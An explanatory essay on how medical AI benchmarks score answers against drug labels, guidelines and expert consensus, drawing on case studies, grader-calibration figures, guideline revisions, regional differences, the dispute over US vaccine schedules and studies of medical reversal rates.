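A 28-year-old woman had chronic pancreatitis, a painful, lasting inflammation of the pancreas, and was hospitalized nine times in a year. She did not drink alcohol, a common cause, and nobody in her family had the disease. But she had methylmalonic acidemia, a rare metabolic disorder that raises the risk of pancreatitis, and a genetic test found the R668C variant in one of her two copies of the *CFTR* gene.

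Cells use the CFTR gene to make a chloride channel. When the channel works badly, the pancreas produces thick secretions that block its ducts (Johns and Rowe, 2019, *The effect of CFTR modulators on a cystic fibrosis patient*). People with two faulty copies of the gene have cystic fibrosis. Carriers have only one and usually don't develop the disease. But they are four times as likely as other people to develop chronic pancreatitis with no known cause, according to the case report *Idiopathic chronic pancreatitis treated with ivacaftor in a CFTR carrier* (Tang, Cruz and Konczal, 2022).

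The drug ivacaftor keeps the chloride channel open more of the time. It is approved only for cystic fibrosis, but laboratory studies had shown that it improves the function of channels with the R668C variant. The patient was not a candidate for surgery, and no drug specifically treats her condition, so her doctors obtained ivacaftor under compassionate use, which lets patients receive a drug outside its approved uses.

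Her symptoms resolved, and she had no further hospital stays for pancreatitis. She needed less pain medication, and scans showed that the inflammation had gone. Tang and colleagues concluded that such drugs may help some carriers, but that doctors would have to study more patients to prove it.

### How "ineffective" passed the label checks

Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a multiple-choice question about how useful ivacaftor would be for resolving this patient's pancreatitis. The options were:

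- **A:** the drug's side effects rule it out.
- **B:** it works, and the evidence is strong.
- **C:** it works, but the evidence is weak ("effective, with low certainty").
- **D:** it does not work ("ineffective").

They consider C correct because the drug worked but the evidence for it was thin. They then tested whether D could pass the automated checks used to build the RxQA benchmark.

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin et al., 2025) introduced RxQA to test how well Google's medical dialogue system, AMIE, reasons about medicines. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash drafted the 600 questions from American and British drug information and then checked them. In one check, it used the drug information to judge whether the proposed answer to a question was correct. In separate checks, it judged whether any other option was also correct and checked for clarity.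 Pharmacists then revised the questions that passed.

When Kaul and Khurshid supplied the ivacaftor label and proposed D as the answer, Gemini 1.5 Flash judged D correct in both correctness checks. Two newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, made the same mistake. If D had become the answer key, a model that chose C would have lost the point.

Gemini's replies wrongly treated the lack of label approval for this condition as showing that ivacaftor would not work. A label limits what a manufacturer may claim when marketing a drug, and it leaves out off-label uses whether or not they work. Kaul and Khurshid add that American courts have declined to treat labels as the standard of care, and that off-label prescriptions make up 30% to 80% of all medication use in some fields.

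Gemini 1.5 Flash may also have misstated the label in its answer that R668C was not among the variants that respond to ivacaftor. R668C is on the list of responsive variants in both the manufacturer's August 2023 label (Vertex's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*) and the March 2026 label on file at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Kaul and Khurshid do not date the label they used, so it could have been an older edition.

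A misreading would not fully explain the failure, though. Kaul and Khurshid repeated the test with Trikafta, a combination of three drugs that includes ivacaftor. This time Gemini's reply mentioned that the label lists R668C as responsive in the laboratory, but it still approved "ineffective".

One remedy would be to let the checker reply that the label does not settle the question. *FDARxBench* (2026), a drug-label benchmark, tests whether models refuse questions that cannot be answered from the label. The prompts for RxQA's two correctness checks do not mention this possibility.

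### The same question with the case report attached

Gemini might have been right to doubt a treatment with so little evidence. To check this, Kaul and Khurshid ran two control tests in which they gave the model both the case report and the label.

| Documents | Patient | Prompt | Gemini's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Woman with R668C | Proposes "ineffective" | Ineffective |
| Label and case report | Woman with R668C | Asks for an answer | Effective, low certainty |
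| Label and case report | Man who drinks heavily | Asks for an answer | Ineffective |

The man in the last row is invented. He is 42, has drunk heavily for more than 15 years and has a normal *CFTR* gene, so ivacaftor would almost certainly not help him. The case report therefore did not lead Gemini to recommend the drug for everyone with pancreatitis. All three versions of the model gave the same answers. Kaul and Khurshid conclude that Gemini could reason about the case well enough and that the fault lay in the text it had to treat as true.

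The control tests are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they could have been, because the prompt changed along with the documents. The user had already proposed D in the original checks but only asked for an answer in the control tests, and language models tend to agree with what a user proposes. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the documents, Kaul and Khurshid would have needed to ask the open question with only the label attached, and their paper reports no such test.

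The man was also an easy case because his illness had an obvious cause and he did not carry a variant that the drug acts on. A carrier who drank heavily would have been a harder test of the model's judgement.

### Swelling caused by a heart medicine

The other patient is the 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen legs. She took five medicines, and three of them formed a prescribing cascade, in which a doctor mistakes a drug's side effect for a new illness and prescribes another drug to treat it. Diltiazem, which slows the heart and relaxes blood vessels, was making her legs swell. She took furosemide for the swelling, a diuretic that removes potassium along with fluid, so she also needed potassium tablets.

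A recent scan had shown that her heart was pumping much more weakly than before. She often did not take her medicines as prescribed, and she was unsteady on her feet. In *Optimizing Medications in Patients with Cardiovascular Disease*, Ha, Meyer and colleagues (2021) describe how a pharmacist and a cardiologist resolved the cascade together, after which her symptoms improved notably.

Kaul and Khurshid gave OpenEvidence the details of the case and asked it for the next steps in treatment. It described its recommendations as "guideline-directed medical therapy". The table compares them with what her clinicians did.

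| Fact about the patient | Her clinicians | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Takes diltiazem, which can cause swelling | Replaced it with losartan | Did not mention it |
| Has swollen legs | Lowered the furosemide dose | Raised it, for example from 40 to 80 mg a day |
| Has low potassium | Lowered the drug that depletes it | Raised that drug, but added one that retains potassium |
| Misses doses | Changed metoprolol from twice to once a day | Advised counselling, and added two medicines |

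OpenEvidence's answer repeated that she was unsteady and missed doses, but its plan would have left her on at least seven medicines instead of five. It did not mention that a higher diuretic dose might lower her blood pressure and make her more likely to fall.

A guideline-based rubric could easily give OpenEvidence's answer a higher score than the plan that worked. Suppose an evaluator awarded one point each for adding an SGLT2 inhibitor (a standard drug for a weakly pumping heart), adding spironolactone, treating the swelling with more diuretic, and stopping diltiazem. OpenEvidence's answer would score 3 out of 4, and the successful plan would score 1.

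Kaul and Khurshid are only partly right to argue that the answer failed because it followed guidelines, which don't address prescribing cascades. The 2022 American heart failure guideline advises against diltiazem for patients whose hearts pump weakly, and Pharmacy Times' *Clinical Overview Potentially Harmful Medications in Heart Failure* explains that such drugs weaken the heart muscle further. An answer that followed this guideline would have recommended stopping diltiazem, which was causing the swelling, even without identifying the cascade.

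OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians recommended stopping or tapering diltiazem because of the weak heart, which would have removed the cause of the swelling. It also suggested once-daily medicines where possible and warned against an aggressive increase in the diuretic for an unsteady patient with low potassium. Kaul and Khurshid rate it only slightly above OpenEvidence because it did not identify the cascade or recommend less furosemide. ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI's version for medical organisations, also missed the cascade and suggested temporarily increasing the diuretic.

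Professional advice also covers prescribing cascades. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) gives nearly the same example, in which a drug in diltiazem's class causes swelling and a doctor adds a diuretic when changing the original drug might have been best. Cardiology Magazine (2025) quotes a clinician who tells colleagues to treat any new symptom in an older patient as drug-related until proven otherwise. The American Heart Association's *Deprescribing in Patients With Cardiovascular Disease Experiencing Polypharmacy* (2026) lists prescribing cascades and missed doses as reasons to consider withdrawing medicines.

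The clinicians' plan was therefore less unorthodox than it seems compared with OpenEvidence's answer. It departed from the usual treatment for swelling but agreed with other accepted advice. An evaluator who built a rubric from the heart failure guideline alone would miss that agreement, but might notice it by also consulting advice on older patients.

### How much two recoveries can prove

A treatment can work for a patient even when another treatment had a better chance of working. Suppose an unproven drug helps 10 patients in 100 and the standard treatment helps 40. Doctors who gave the unproven drug to 100 patients could publish ten truthful reports of recovery. A benchmark built from those reports would give higher scores to models that recommended the worse treatment.

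For the woman with pancreatitis, ivacaftor was a reasonable choice even before anyone knew the result, because she had few alternatives and the drug had a plausible way of working. Her recovery is also hard to put down to chance. If hospital stays had continued at random at a rate of nine a year, the probability of having none in the following six months would be

e^(−4.5) ≈ 0.011

or about 1%. The true probability is probably higher, because attacks can come in clusters and doctors tend to try new treatments when a patient is at her worst.

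Later evidence mostly supports the treatment. The patient advocacy group Mission: Cure lists a study of 32 children with pancreatitis, whose attack rate fell by 85% on drugs that act on the CFTR channel. A 2026 summary from the European Cystic Fibrosis Society describes four patients without cystic fibrosis who received such drugs for recurrent pancreatitis. But nobody has completed a randomised trial, and Jose (2026), in *Resolution of recurrent pancreatitis and nutritional recovery with CFTR modulator therapy*, calls the drugs' role in such patients poorly defined.

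It is less clear which change helped the heart patient. Her clinicians stopped diltiazem, started losartan, simplified her metoprolol and reduced her furosemide, and any of these could have contributed. Her improved symptoms do not show that it was right to leave out the drugs OpenEvidence suggested, which reduce deaths and hospital stays in patients whose hearts pump weakly. Stopping diltiazem and then adding one of those drugs might have been better than either plan.

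Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge that both cases involve considerable scientific uncertainty. The ivacaftor question accounts for some of this uncertainty, because "effective, with low certainty" is a much weaker claim than "effective". The example only requires "ineffective" to be wrong, even if ivacaftor is not a proven treatment, and a label that doesn't mention pancreatitis doesn't support so firm an answer. However, the question has no option for "unknown", so a doctor who thought the drug had a one-in-five chance of working might reasonably have rejected both C and D.

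Kaul and Khurshid also chose the cases themselves. They respond to doubts about such borderline examples by arguing that they face an unusually high burden of proof. Nobody can check most benchmark answers one by one, so users have to trust the method that produced them. To show that the method is unsound, a critic needs a case with substantial published evidence that the label or guideline omits and the model has not learned. Such cases are hard to find and will usually be borderline.

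Hand-picked examples can show that the method can fail, but not how often. Neither case was an item in a published benchmark. Kaul and Khurshid wrote the ivacaftor question and did not put it through RxQA's clarity check or its review by pharmacists, who might have rejected it. Questions drafted from a drug label are also likely to be ones that the label answers, such as the dose of ivacaftor for an adult with moderate liver disease (150 mg once a day). The method is probably more likely to fail on TreatmentPC, a similar benchmark whose questions no pharmacist reviewed. Estimating the error rate would require drawing a random sample of items from these benchmarks and comparing the answers with all the published evidence.

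### Treatment outcomes as the standard

Kaul and Khurshid want evaluators to rely less on labels, guidelines and clinicians' opinions and more on what happened to patients after treatment. They would prefer to test a model by having it predict the results of completed randomised trials. For example, a model might estimate how much one drug reduces hospital stays compared with another, and be scored on how close it came to the trial's result. Where no trial exists, evaluators could use estimates from patient records that the model had not seen. Clinicians would still judge qualities such as empathy and ethics.

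Few evaluations now use real outcomes as the standard. Kaul and Khurshid classified 789 studies that tested language models on treatment, at least nominally. The standard was guidelines or human opinion in 702 and real outcomes in 51. Of the 180 studies that focused on treatment and could serve as reusable benchmarks, 16 used real outcomes, and none of those outcomes came from a randomised trial. Only 4 of the 789 studies used product labels as the standard, so the weakness in the ivacaftor example affects far fewer evaluations than reliance on guidelines does.

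They also want developers to train models on long-term patient records, as trainee doctors learn partly by seeing how their patients fare. They concede that most such databases are not ready for this and that the shift may take years. Records are also hard to interpret because doctors give different treatments to different patients. If the sickest patients receive a certain drug, they may do worse than others even when the drug helps them.

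Kaul and Khurshid's standard would not easily have counted the two unorthodox answers as correct. No completed trial covers ivacaftor for carriers with pancreatitis, so a benchmark of trial results could not include the question. A trial of furosemide in heart failure would not show whether one woman's swelling came from diltiazem. Kaul and Khurshid note that single-patient trials, which alternate treatment and no treatment, can also serve as evidence. But few doctors would stop ivacaftor in a patient who had been hospitalized nine times in a year just to see whether she relapsed.

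### Flawed trials, average effects and the need to conform

Randomised trials can also mislead, because they may be too small, lose patients partway through, or admit only patients who are healthier than those doctors usually treat. Kaul and Khurshid reply that these features are on record, so a model can learn how they affect results and separate a trial's bias from the drug's true effect. This could work for faults that recur across many well-described trials, but it would be much less reliable for a fault that nobody reported.

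Even a perfect trial measures an average. It compares a group of patients who received the treatment with a group who did not:

average effect = mean outcome with treatment − mean outcome without it

Suppose ivacaftor prevented 80% of attacks in patients whose pancreatitis involved the CFTR channel and none in the rest. Kaul and Khurshid cite early evidence that such problems may account for 30% to 40% of unexplained cases. If the share were 35%, and all patients had attacks equally often, a trial in unexplained pancreatitis would find an average reduction of

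0.35 × 80% = 28%

That figure is far too low for a carrier like the woman in the case report and far too high for most other patients. Kaul and Khurshid reply that researchers can use individual patients' data from a trial to estimate effects in subgroups and, under stronger assumptions, in individuals. A subgroup analysis would reveal the difference here if the researchers had tested patients' genes and enrolled enough carriers.

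The last objection is a practical one, that hospitals will only use a medical AI system if it conforms to guidelines and to what clinicians accept. Kaul and Khurshid answer that they want to improve on this situation, since medical evidence is full of uncertainty and controversy that AI should help resolve. This answer suits researchers better than a hospital choosing a system today, because the hospital's doctors need to know when the system's advice departs from accepted care.

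An evaluator could meet both needs by reporting two scores, one for guideline adherence and one for predicting patients' outcomes. If a model predicted outcomes well but often departed from a particular recommendation, guideline writers would have a reason to re-examine that recommendation. This would also serve Kaul and Khurshid's long-term aim of having medical AI help write guidelines instead of only citing them.

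## BMJ Best Practice: when accepted advice differs by date or country

A score for guideline adherence depends on which recommendations the evaluator uses, and these differ by year and country. In November 2026, Bergamaschi and colleagues at Google published an evaluation that measures both effects. They based it on *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians, and worked with its British publisher.

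### From reference articles to patient scenarios

The evaluation uses 436 articles, and most cover a single condition each. Of these, 354 come from the US edition. The other 82 come from the International edition and cover topics on which regional advice differs. Where evidence is scarce or mixed, the articles give expert opinion, which becomes part of the standard.

The language model Gemini 3 Flash first turned each article into lists of competing diagnoses, tests and complications, along with a treatment decision tree. In the tree for atrial fibrillation, for example, an unstable patient needs an electric shock to restore the heart's rhythm, while a stable one needs drugs to control the heart rate and prevent clots. For each list item or path through a tree, the model then wrote two to four patient scenarios, some typical and some not. Each scenario came with an open question and the diagnosis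 and actions expected in a good answer.

Automated checks compared the scenarios with the source article, and the model rewrote any that failed, up to five times. This produced 32,621 scenarios. Bergamaschi and colleagues drew 3,200 of them, split equally among diagnosis, tests, treatment and complications. Specialist clinicians did not review the scenarios individually.

When the model turned an article into lists and trees, a checker had to flag any drug, dose or test that the article did not mention, even if it was medically correct. This rule keeps invented medicine out of the expected answers, but it also excludes sound treatments that the article omits, including unorthodox ones.

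### How well the grader matched physicians

An automated grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compares each answer with the expected one and gives it a score from 1 to 4:

| Score | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Adherent or acceptable | Follows the recommendation, or makes a different but clinically appropriate choice |
| 3 | Minor deviation | Safe but not ideal, such as leaving out routine monitoring |
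| 2 | Moderate deviation | An important omission or poor choice, without immediate risk of severe harm |
| 1 | Major deviation | A contraindicated treatment, an unsafe dose or a missed life-threatening sign |

Guideline adherence is the share of answers that score 4. On the 3,200 scenarios, adherence ranged from 71.6% to 83.1% across seven Gemini models working without search or reference text. Fewer than 1% of their answers were major deviations.

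To calibrate the grader, nine primary care physicians confirmed or corrected its ratings of 200 AI-written plans. Bergamaschi and colleagues then adjusted the grader's instructions to fit the physicians' ratings. The adjusted grader gave exactly the same score as the physicians in 178 of the 200 cases (89.0%).

That figure probably overstates how well the grader agrees with physicians. The physicians saw its first rating before giving their own, which may have influenced them, and the team used the same 200 plans to adjust the grader and to test it. The physicians also gave 158 of the plans the top score of 4, so a grader that always gave a 4 would have matched them 79% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out to about 0.67.

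The grader was less reliable on the 42 plans that physicians marked down, giving 13 of them the top score. Bergamaschi and colleagues call for independent, blinded tests of the grader, including on the scenarios about revised and regional advice.

### What counts as "clinically appropriate"

An answer can get the top score of 4 without matching the article. The scale gives an equivalent drug from the same class as an example of an acceptable alternative. A plan that prescribes such a drug should therefore score 4, though it might score zero under a narrowly worded rubric. The grader is also told to accept valid alternative tests and, in many cases, plans that leave later decisions to a suitable specialist.

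The clause covers other ways of doing what the article recommends, but hardly covers disagreement with the recommendation. The instructions forbid the grader to use outside opinions to override the article's thresholds, its classification of the illness or its choice of care setting. They also class the omission of a core first-line drug as a moderate deviation. In 1986, a plan to treat a stomach ulcer with antibiotics alone would probably have scored 2, because antibiotics are not equivalent to acid-reducing drugs. A dangerous plan would score 1. Bergamaschi and colleagues publish the full distribution of scores, so a reader can tell the two apart, but the adherence figure counts both as failures.

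The grader decides whether each alternative is appropriate. Physicians influenced its decisions through their 200 ratings, but none of them reviews a new answer before the grader scores it. The grader, the systems it grades and the model that wrote the scenarios also belong to the same model family. If they all lack the same piece of knowledge, the grader may treat a well-supported alternative as an error.

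### The same answer before and after a revision

To test how models handle revised advice, Bergamaschi and colleagues compared US articles from December 2025 with those from September 2026. They found substantive clinical changes in 140 of the 354 topics (about 40%). They used these changes to build 630 scenarios in which the old and new advice lead to different decisions.

On average, the seven models followed the new advice in 70.9% of their answers. That average rose to 75.5% with web search and to 85.9% with the revised article. Every model did worse with the old article than with no article.

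One revision concerns when to prescribe drugs for mildly raised blood pressure. In the scenario, a 57-year-old man has stage 1 hypertension and an 8.4% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The older advice was to start a drug at a risk of 10% or more. A 2025 American guideline lowered the threshold to 7.5% and introduced a new risk calculator.

| Advice to the same man | Under the old article | Under the revised article |
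|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle changes only | Correct | Incorrect |
| Lifestyle changes and a drug | Incorrect | Correct |

The new calculator made little difference here, since the old one put his risk at 8.1%. What changed was the level of risk at which experts think a daily drug is worthwhile. If a drug reduces the risk by a fraction *r*, and a patient's risk without it is *p*, the number of similar patients who must take it for ten years to prevent one case is

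1 ÷ (*p* × *r*)

Suppose the drug reduces risk by a quarter. At the old threshold, 40 people would have to take it to prevent one case, and at the new threshold, about 53. At this man's level of risk, it is about 48. Two physicians could agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether he should take the drug. The grader would mark one of them wrong, and the edition would determine which one.

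The reference work also seems to have lagged behind the 2025 guideline. Its article from December of that year apparently still had the old threshold, so an answer based on the latest guideline could have lost credit for a time.

However, Bergamaschi and colleagues found that the models often fell back on the superseded recommendations, so most departures from the new advice in this test were probably not early answers. Supplying the revised article removed about half of the failures, which suggests that many of them came from missing or unrecalled information rather than a reasoned objection to the change. A consensus criterion is useful for catching such errors if the evaluator keeps it up to date.

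### Whether models know which advice belongs to which year

Two other evaluations looked more closely at how models handle dated advice. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes TempoMed-Bench, a benchmark released in May 2026 and built from successive guidelines by the same organisations on the same topics. A language model extracted the differences between editions and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about them. Each question names the guideline and its year. The five options are the new advice, the old advice, two answers that are wrong under both editions, and "I do not know".

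GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the best of the 14 models tested, chose the new advice about 71% of the time and the old advice about 15% to 17% of the time. Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training text because fewer documents have cited them.

The models did much worse when the question named the older edition. Across the benchmark, their accuracy on the older advice was between 25% and 54% of their accuracy on the newer advice. In one example, two versions of a question differ only in the year and describe a Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver. Under the 2022 Korean guideline she is not obese, because her index is below 25. Under the 2024 guideline she has clinical obesity, because her waist measurement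 confirms excess fat.

Guan and colleagues also asked models whether they agreed with an old or a new recommendation as of each year from 2000 to 2026. Correct answers would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the revision. GPT-5's answers did this in about 4% of cases and followed no coherent pattern in 78%. This part of the study was small, and newer models may do better. One search tool raised GPT-5's accuracy on older advice from 37.7% to 51.9%, while another slightly lowered its accuracy on current advice.

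A model's poor memory for old guidelines may not matter to a patient who wants current advice, but it matters more when the model grades answers from its own knowledge. For example, the 2021 Spanish guideline on rectal cancer reserved monitoring without surgery for clinical trials and selected patients, even if the tumour had disappeared after earlier treatment. The 2025 edition advises doctors to offer monitoring to patients whose tumour has disappeared, because the results are comparable to those of surgery. A grader that cannot date these recommendations cannot tell whether a 2022 answer in favour of monitoring followed the guideline or was ahead of it.

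ChronoEvo, released in October 2026, tests how models respond when they are given the new advice. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used the guideline histories from TempoMed-Bench to identify 1,709 revised recommendations. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. An automated grader judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct and included the whole revision.

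| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Even the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified many changes that it did not fully include in its advice. For example, an answer might mention a newly recommended drug but leave out the restriction on who should receive it. Prompting Qwen3-4B to put the updated evidence first reduced the share of answers that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not measurably increase the share that included the whole revision.

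Outdated content was more common when a guideline had changed only the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7% of Qwen3-4B's answers) than when it had added a new one (3.0%). A model may therefore present a recommendation as firm after the guideline has weakened it. A criterion that checks only whether the answer names the right treatment would not detect this.

Two clinicians reviewed 300 of the answers and found that 144 did not include the whole revision. They judged 61 of these clinically incorrect and the other 83 acceptable. A strict adherence score would fail all 144, so Zeng and colleagues recommend measuring correctness and completeness separately.

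### Right in one country and wrong in another

For the regional test, Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 731 pairs of scenarios on topics where the US and International articles disagree. The two patients in each pair have the same clinical problem but live in different countries, and the model is told where each one lives. The Japanese adaptation of HealthBench by Hisada and colleagues could not separate foreign medical rules from changes in wording. These pairs come closer to doing so because each is built around a specific disagreement between the two editions.

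One pair features a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who is otherwise at low risk, with a 4.5% chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. American guidelines recommend a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for all adults aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes. The International article follows Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends calculating the risk first and routinely offering a statin only if it is 10% or more. An answer that starts her on a statin would therefore agree with accepted advice in the United States but not in Britain.

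The clause about appropriate alternatives is unlikely to make an answer based on American advice acceptable in Manchester. For these scenarios, the expected answer states what the local edition recommends and which advice from the other edition to avoid. The grader also receives a checklist on that difference. The test therefore accounts for regional rules, but it counts a practice accepted by most American specialists as an error in a British scenario.

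Without search or articles, the models scored 11.1 percentage points higher on the US scenarios. The table shows the averages, some of which are calculated from the published differences.

| What the model receives | US scenarios | International scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario only | about 69% | about 58% |
| Scenario and web search | about 69% | about 62% |
| Scenario and the correct regional article | 82.4% | 77.0% |

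Giving models the correct article cut the gap to 5.4 points. About half of the original gap therefore seems to come from models lacking or failing to recall the international advice. The rest may come from harder rules, or from a tendency to apply American rules even when the article contradicts them. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe answers that used British terms, such as 999 for an emergency call, but applied criteria more typical of the US.

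The test covers only a small part of the variation in medical advice between countries. The International edition combines guidelines from Britain, Europe, Oceania, the US and elsewhere, and both editions mainly reflect wealthy health systems. An answer that suits a clinic in Kenya, where some of the recommended tests and drugs may be unavailable, could be marked wrong under either edition.

### Why physicians scored 50.5%

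The same nine physicians also wrote their own plans for the 200 scenarios. They could consult ordinary reference works but not AI. Of these plans, 50.5% scored 4 and 2.0% were major deviations. After the physicians read an AI model's recommendation and revised their plans, the share scoring 4 rose to 70.0%.

Bergamaschi and colleagues give several reasons for the low initial score, including that more than half of the scenarios involved hospital or specialist care, which primary care physicians do not usually provide. The physicians scored 30.2% on the specialist cases but still only about 61% on the primary care cases, so the mix of cases explains only part of the low score.

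Another reason is that physicians write short notes, concentrate on the most useful next steps, spread tests over several visits and save referrals for patients who need them. A language model can easily list every test and precaution in the textbook. The scoring penalises omissions more than unnecessary tests, so it favours the longer list. A physician who sensibly leaves a scan until the next visit, to be done only if the pain persists, may lose marks, although the grader's instructions allow some tests to wait.

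The rise to 70.0% may therefore partly reflect more thorough notes. The physicians also had a second chance to think about each case, and no comparison group revised its plans without AI. The team had checked the grader only on plans written by AI, so nobody knows how accurate it is on a physician's shorthand.

These results also give reason to doubt that a reference article represents what experts accept. If about half of the plans that practising physicians write fall short of the expected plan in some way, an evaluator cannot assume that experts agree on every test the article lists. Some omissions will be mistakes and others will be sensible decisions to leave out a test, but the published scores do not distinguish between them.

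### Two vaccine schedules in the United States

Specifying the country is not enough when two authorities within it disagree. In the US, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issues vaccine recommendations with advice from a panel of outside experts. Before 2025, the panel's decisions also influenced which vaccines insurers covered, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S.* An evaluator could reasonably have used the CDC schedule as the American consensus.

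The federal government then changed both the panel and the childhood schedule. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for children's doctors, and other groups sued. In March 2026, a federal court issued a preliminary injunction against the changes (Techdirt, *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS*, 2026). On August 10, President Trump signed an executive order that called for fewer routine childhood vaccines, separate injections for measles, mumps and rubella, and more visits with fewer vaccines at each.

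Major medical organisations responded that scientific evidence did not support these changes (Parker, 2026, *How to navigate conflicting childhood vaccine guidance*). The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) now maintains its own schedule, which differs from the federal recommendations and is endorsed by 12 medical and health organisations. The AAP describes its schedule as based on continuing review of the latest data (*All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule*, 2026). In October, the government asked an appeals court to lift the block on its appointments to the CDC's vaccine panel, which could not meet in the meantime (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*).

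Suppose a parent asks whether a one-year-old should have the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, and a model's answer is yes. The answer earns credit under a criterion based on the AAP's schedule, but not under one that requires agreement with the August order. An agent that searches for any authoritative document supporting a criterion, as Kaul and Khurshid's did, might find a passage to support either one.

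The endorsements are good evidence that the scientific consensus is closer to the AAP's schedule, whereas specialists disagree about prostate screening. An executive order can change federal policy overnight without any new study or any change in what most experts think. An evaluator who had tied the answer key to federal policy would still have to reverse some marks, and a model that kept giving the same well-supported advice would appear to have become worse.

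The federal schedule remains relevant even when an answer follows the AAP's. A useful answer would explain what paediatricians recommend and why, mention that federal policy differs, and tell the parent to check insurance coverage and the state's school rules. States, not the CDC, decide which vaccines schoolchildren must have. The AAFP is another professional authority, and its *How we make family medicine vaccine recommendations* describes the separate process for family doctors.

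### What a consensus criterion would have to specify

A criterion such as "recommends a statin" is too short to handle these cases. For the woman with diabetes, a fuller version might contain the following:

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Authority | NICE, as summarised in *BMJ Best Practice* |
| Edition | September 2026 |
| Place | United Kingdom |
| Patient | Type 2 diabetes and a ten-year risk below 10% |
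| Recommendation | No routine statin |
| Acceptable alternatives | A statin if she wants one after learning how small the benefit is likely to be |
| Who judges other alternatives | Two physicians who practise in the UK |
| Conflicting authorities | No penalty for mentioning that American guidelines recommend a statin |

The first two rows resemble the dated guidelines that Mutisya and colleagues proposed. The others require further medical judgement, and physicians would need to agree on them before seeing any model's answer. A question that leaves out the patient's country would need a different criterion, such as credit for asking where the patient lives or explaining how the advice varies. For the vaccine question, the evaluator would also have to say whether "consensus" means the view of professional bodies or government policy.

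Bergamaschi and colleagues already have much of what they need for a more informative score. For each revised recommendation, they have the expected answers from the old and new articles, and for each regional pair, they have the expected answer from each edition. They report adherence only to the answer that applies. If they graded every response against both answers, they could distinguish models that follow outdated or foreign advice from models that make other mistakes.

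The same method would help evaluate old answers. If a response from 2024 recommended a drug for the man with stage 1 hypertension, it would fail under the old article but pass under the revised one, and an evaluator could see that it was ahead of the accepted advice. Guan and colleagues' guideline histories could extend this comparison to many other topics, and reviewers could add systematic reviews whose conclusions changed. But a response that fails under every existing edition may be wrong or ahead of them all, and an evaluator would have to examine the evidence to find out which.

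## Medical reversals: how often accepted practice proves wrong, and what the score does then

The best evidence on how often medical consensus is wrong comes from studies of medical reversal. For example, doctors once gave drugs such as flecainide after a heart attack to suppress extra heartbeats, until a trial found that the drugs increased deaths. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* lists this case and distinguishes reversal from replacement, in which a new practice works better than an older one that also works.

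### Counting reversals

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the original articles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. Of the 1,344 articles about a medical practice, 363 tested an established practice. In 146 of these (40.2%) the practice was no better than a lesser treatment, and in 138 (38.0%) it was better. The other 79 were inconclusive.

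Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, extended the search to *JAMA*, the *Lancet* and later years of the *New England Journal*. They found 3,017 randomised trials of a medical practice, and 415 appeared to reverse an established practice. They dropped 19 that a systematic review contradicted, which left 396 reversals. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of these and were inconclusive on 109. The other 78 had no systematic review.

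Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe the 396 reversals as 13% of all the trials, but that total includes 1,373 trials of new practices, which cannot produce a reversal. Of the 1,644 trials that tested an established practice, 24% reversed it. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers cancer journals from 2009 to 2018 and reports a lower rate.

| Where the researchers looked | Tests of established practice | Reversals | Share |
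|---|---|---|---|
| One general journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

Counting guidelines instead of trials gives a much smaller figure. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* compared successive editions of 129 guidelines and found 11 recommendations that a later edition advised against without offering a substitute. A guideline usually contains dozens of recommendations, so this is a tiny share.

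### Why 40% of tests is not 40% of medicine

The 363 tests in the 2013 study covered an unusually doubtful selection of practices, because trials are expensive and researchers have little reason to run one on a practice that nobody doubts. Leading journals may also prefer to publish trials that overturn something. The study therefore does not support the claim by Advisory Board (2013), a health care research company, that "about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective".

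Suppose that 50 of 1,000 accepted practices are ineffective, and that researchers test 40 of those 50 but only 60 of the 950 effective ones. Trials would then reverse 40% of the practices tested, although only 5% of all practices were ineffective. This requires researchers to be about 13 times as likely to test an ineffective practice as an effective one, which is a lot to assume. The 24% rate would require a factor of six, and the 13% rate in cancer journals a factor of about three.

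Some of the reversals did not overturn a consensus. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if it was in a guideline or they could show that people used it outside research. Their list includes wearable activity trackers for weight loss, which many people used but few doctors would have called standard treatment.

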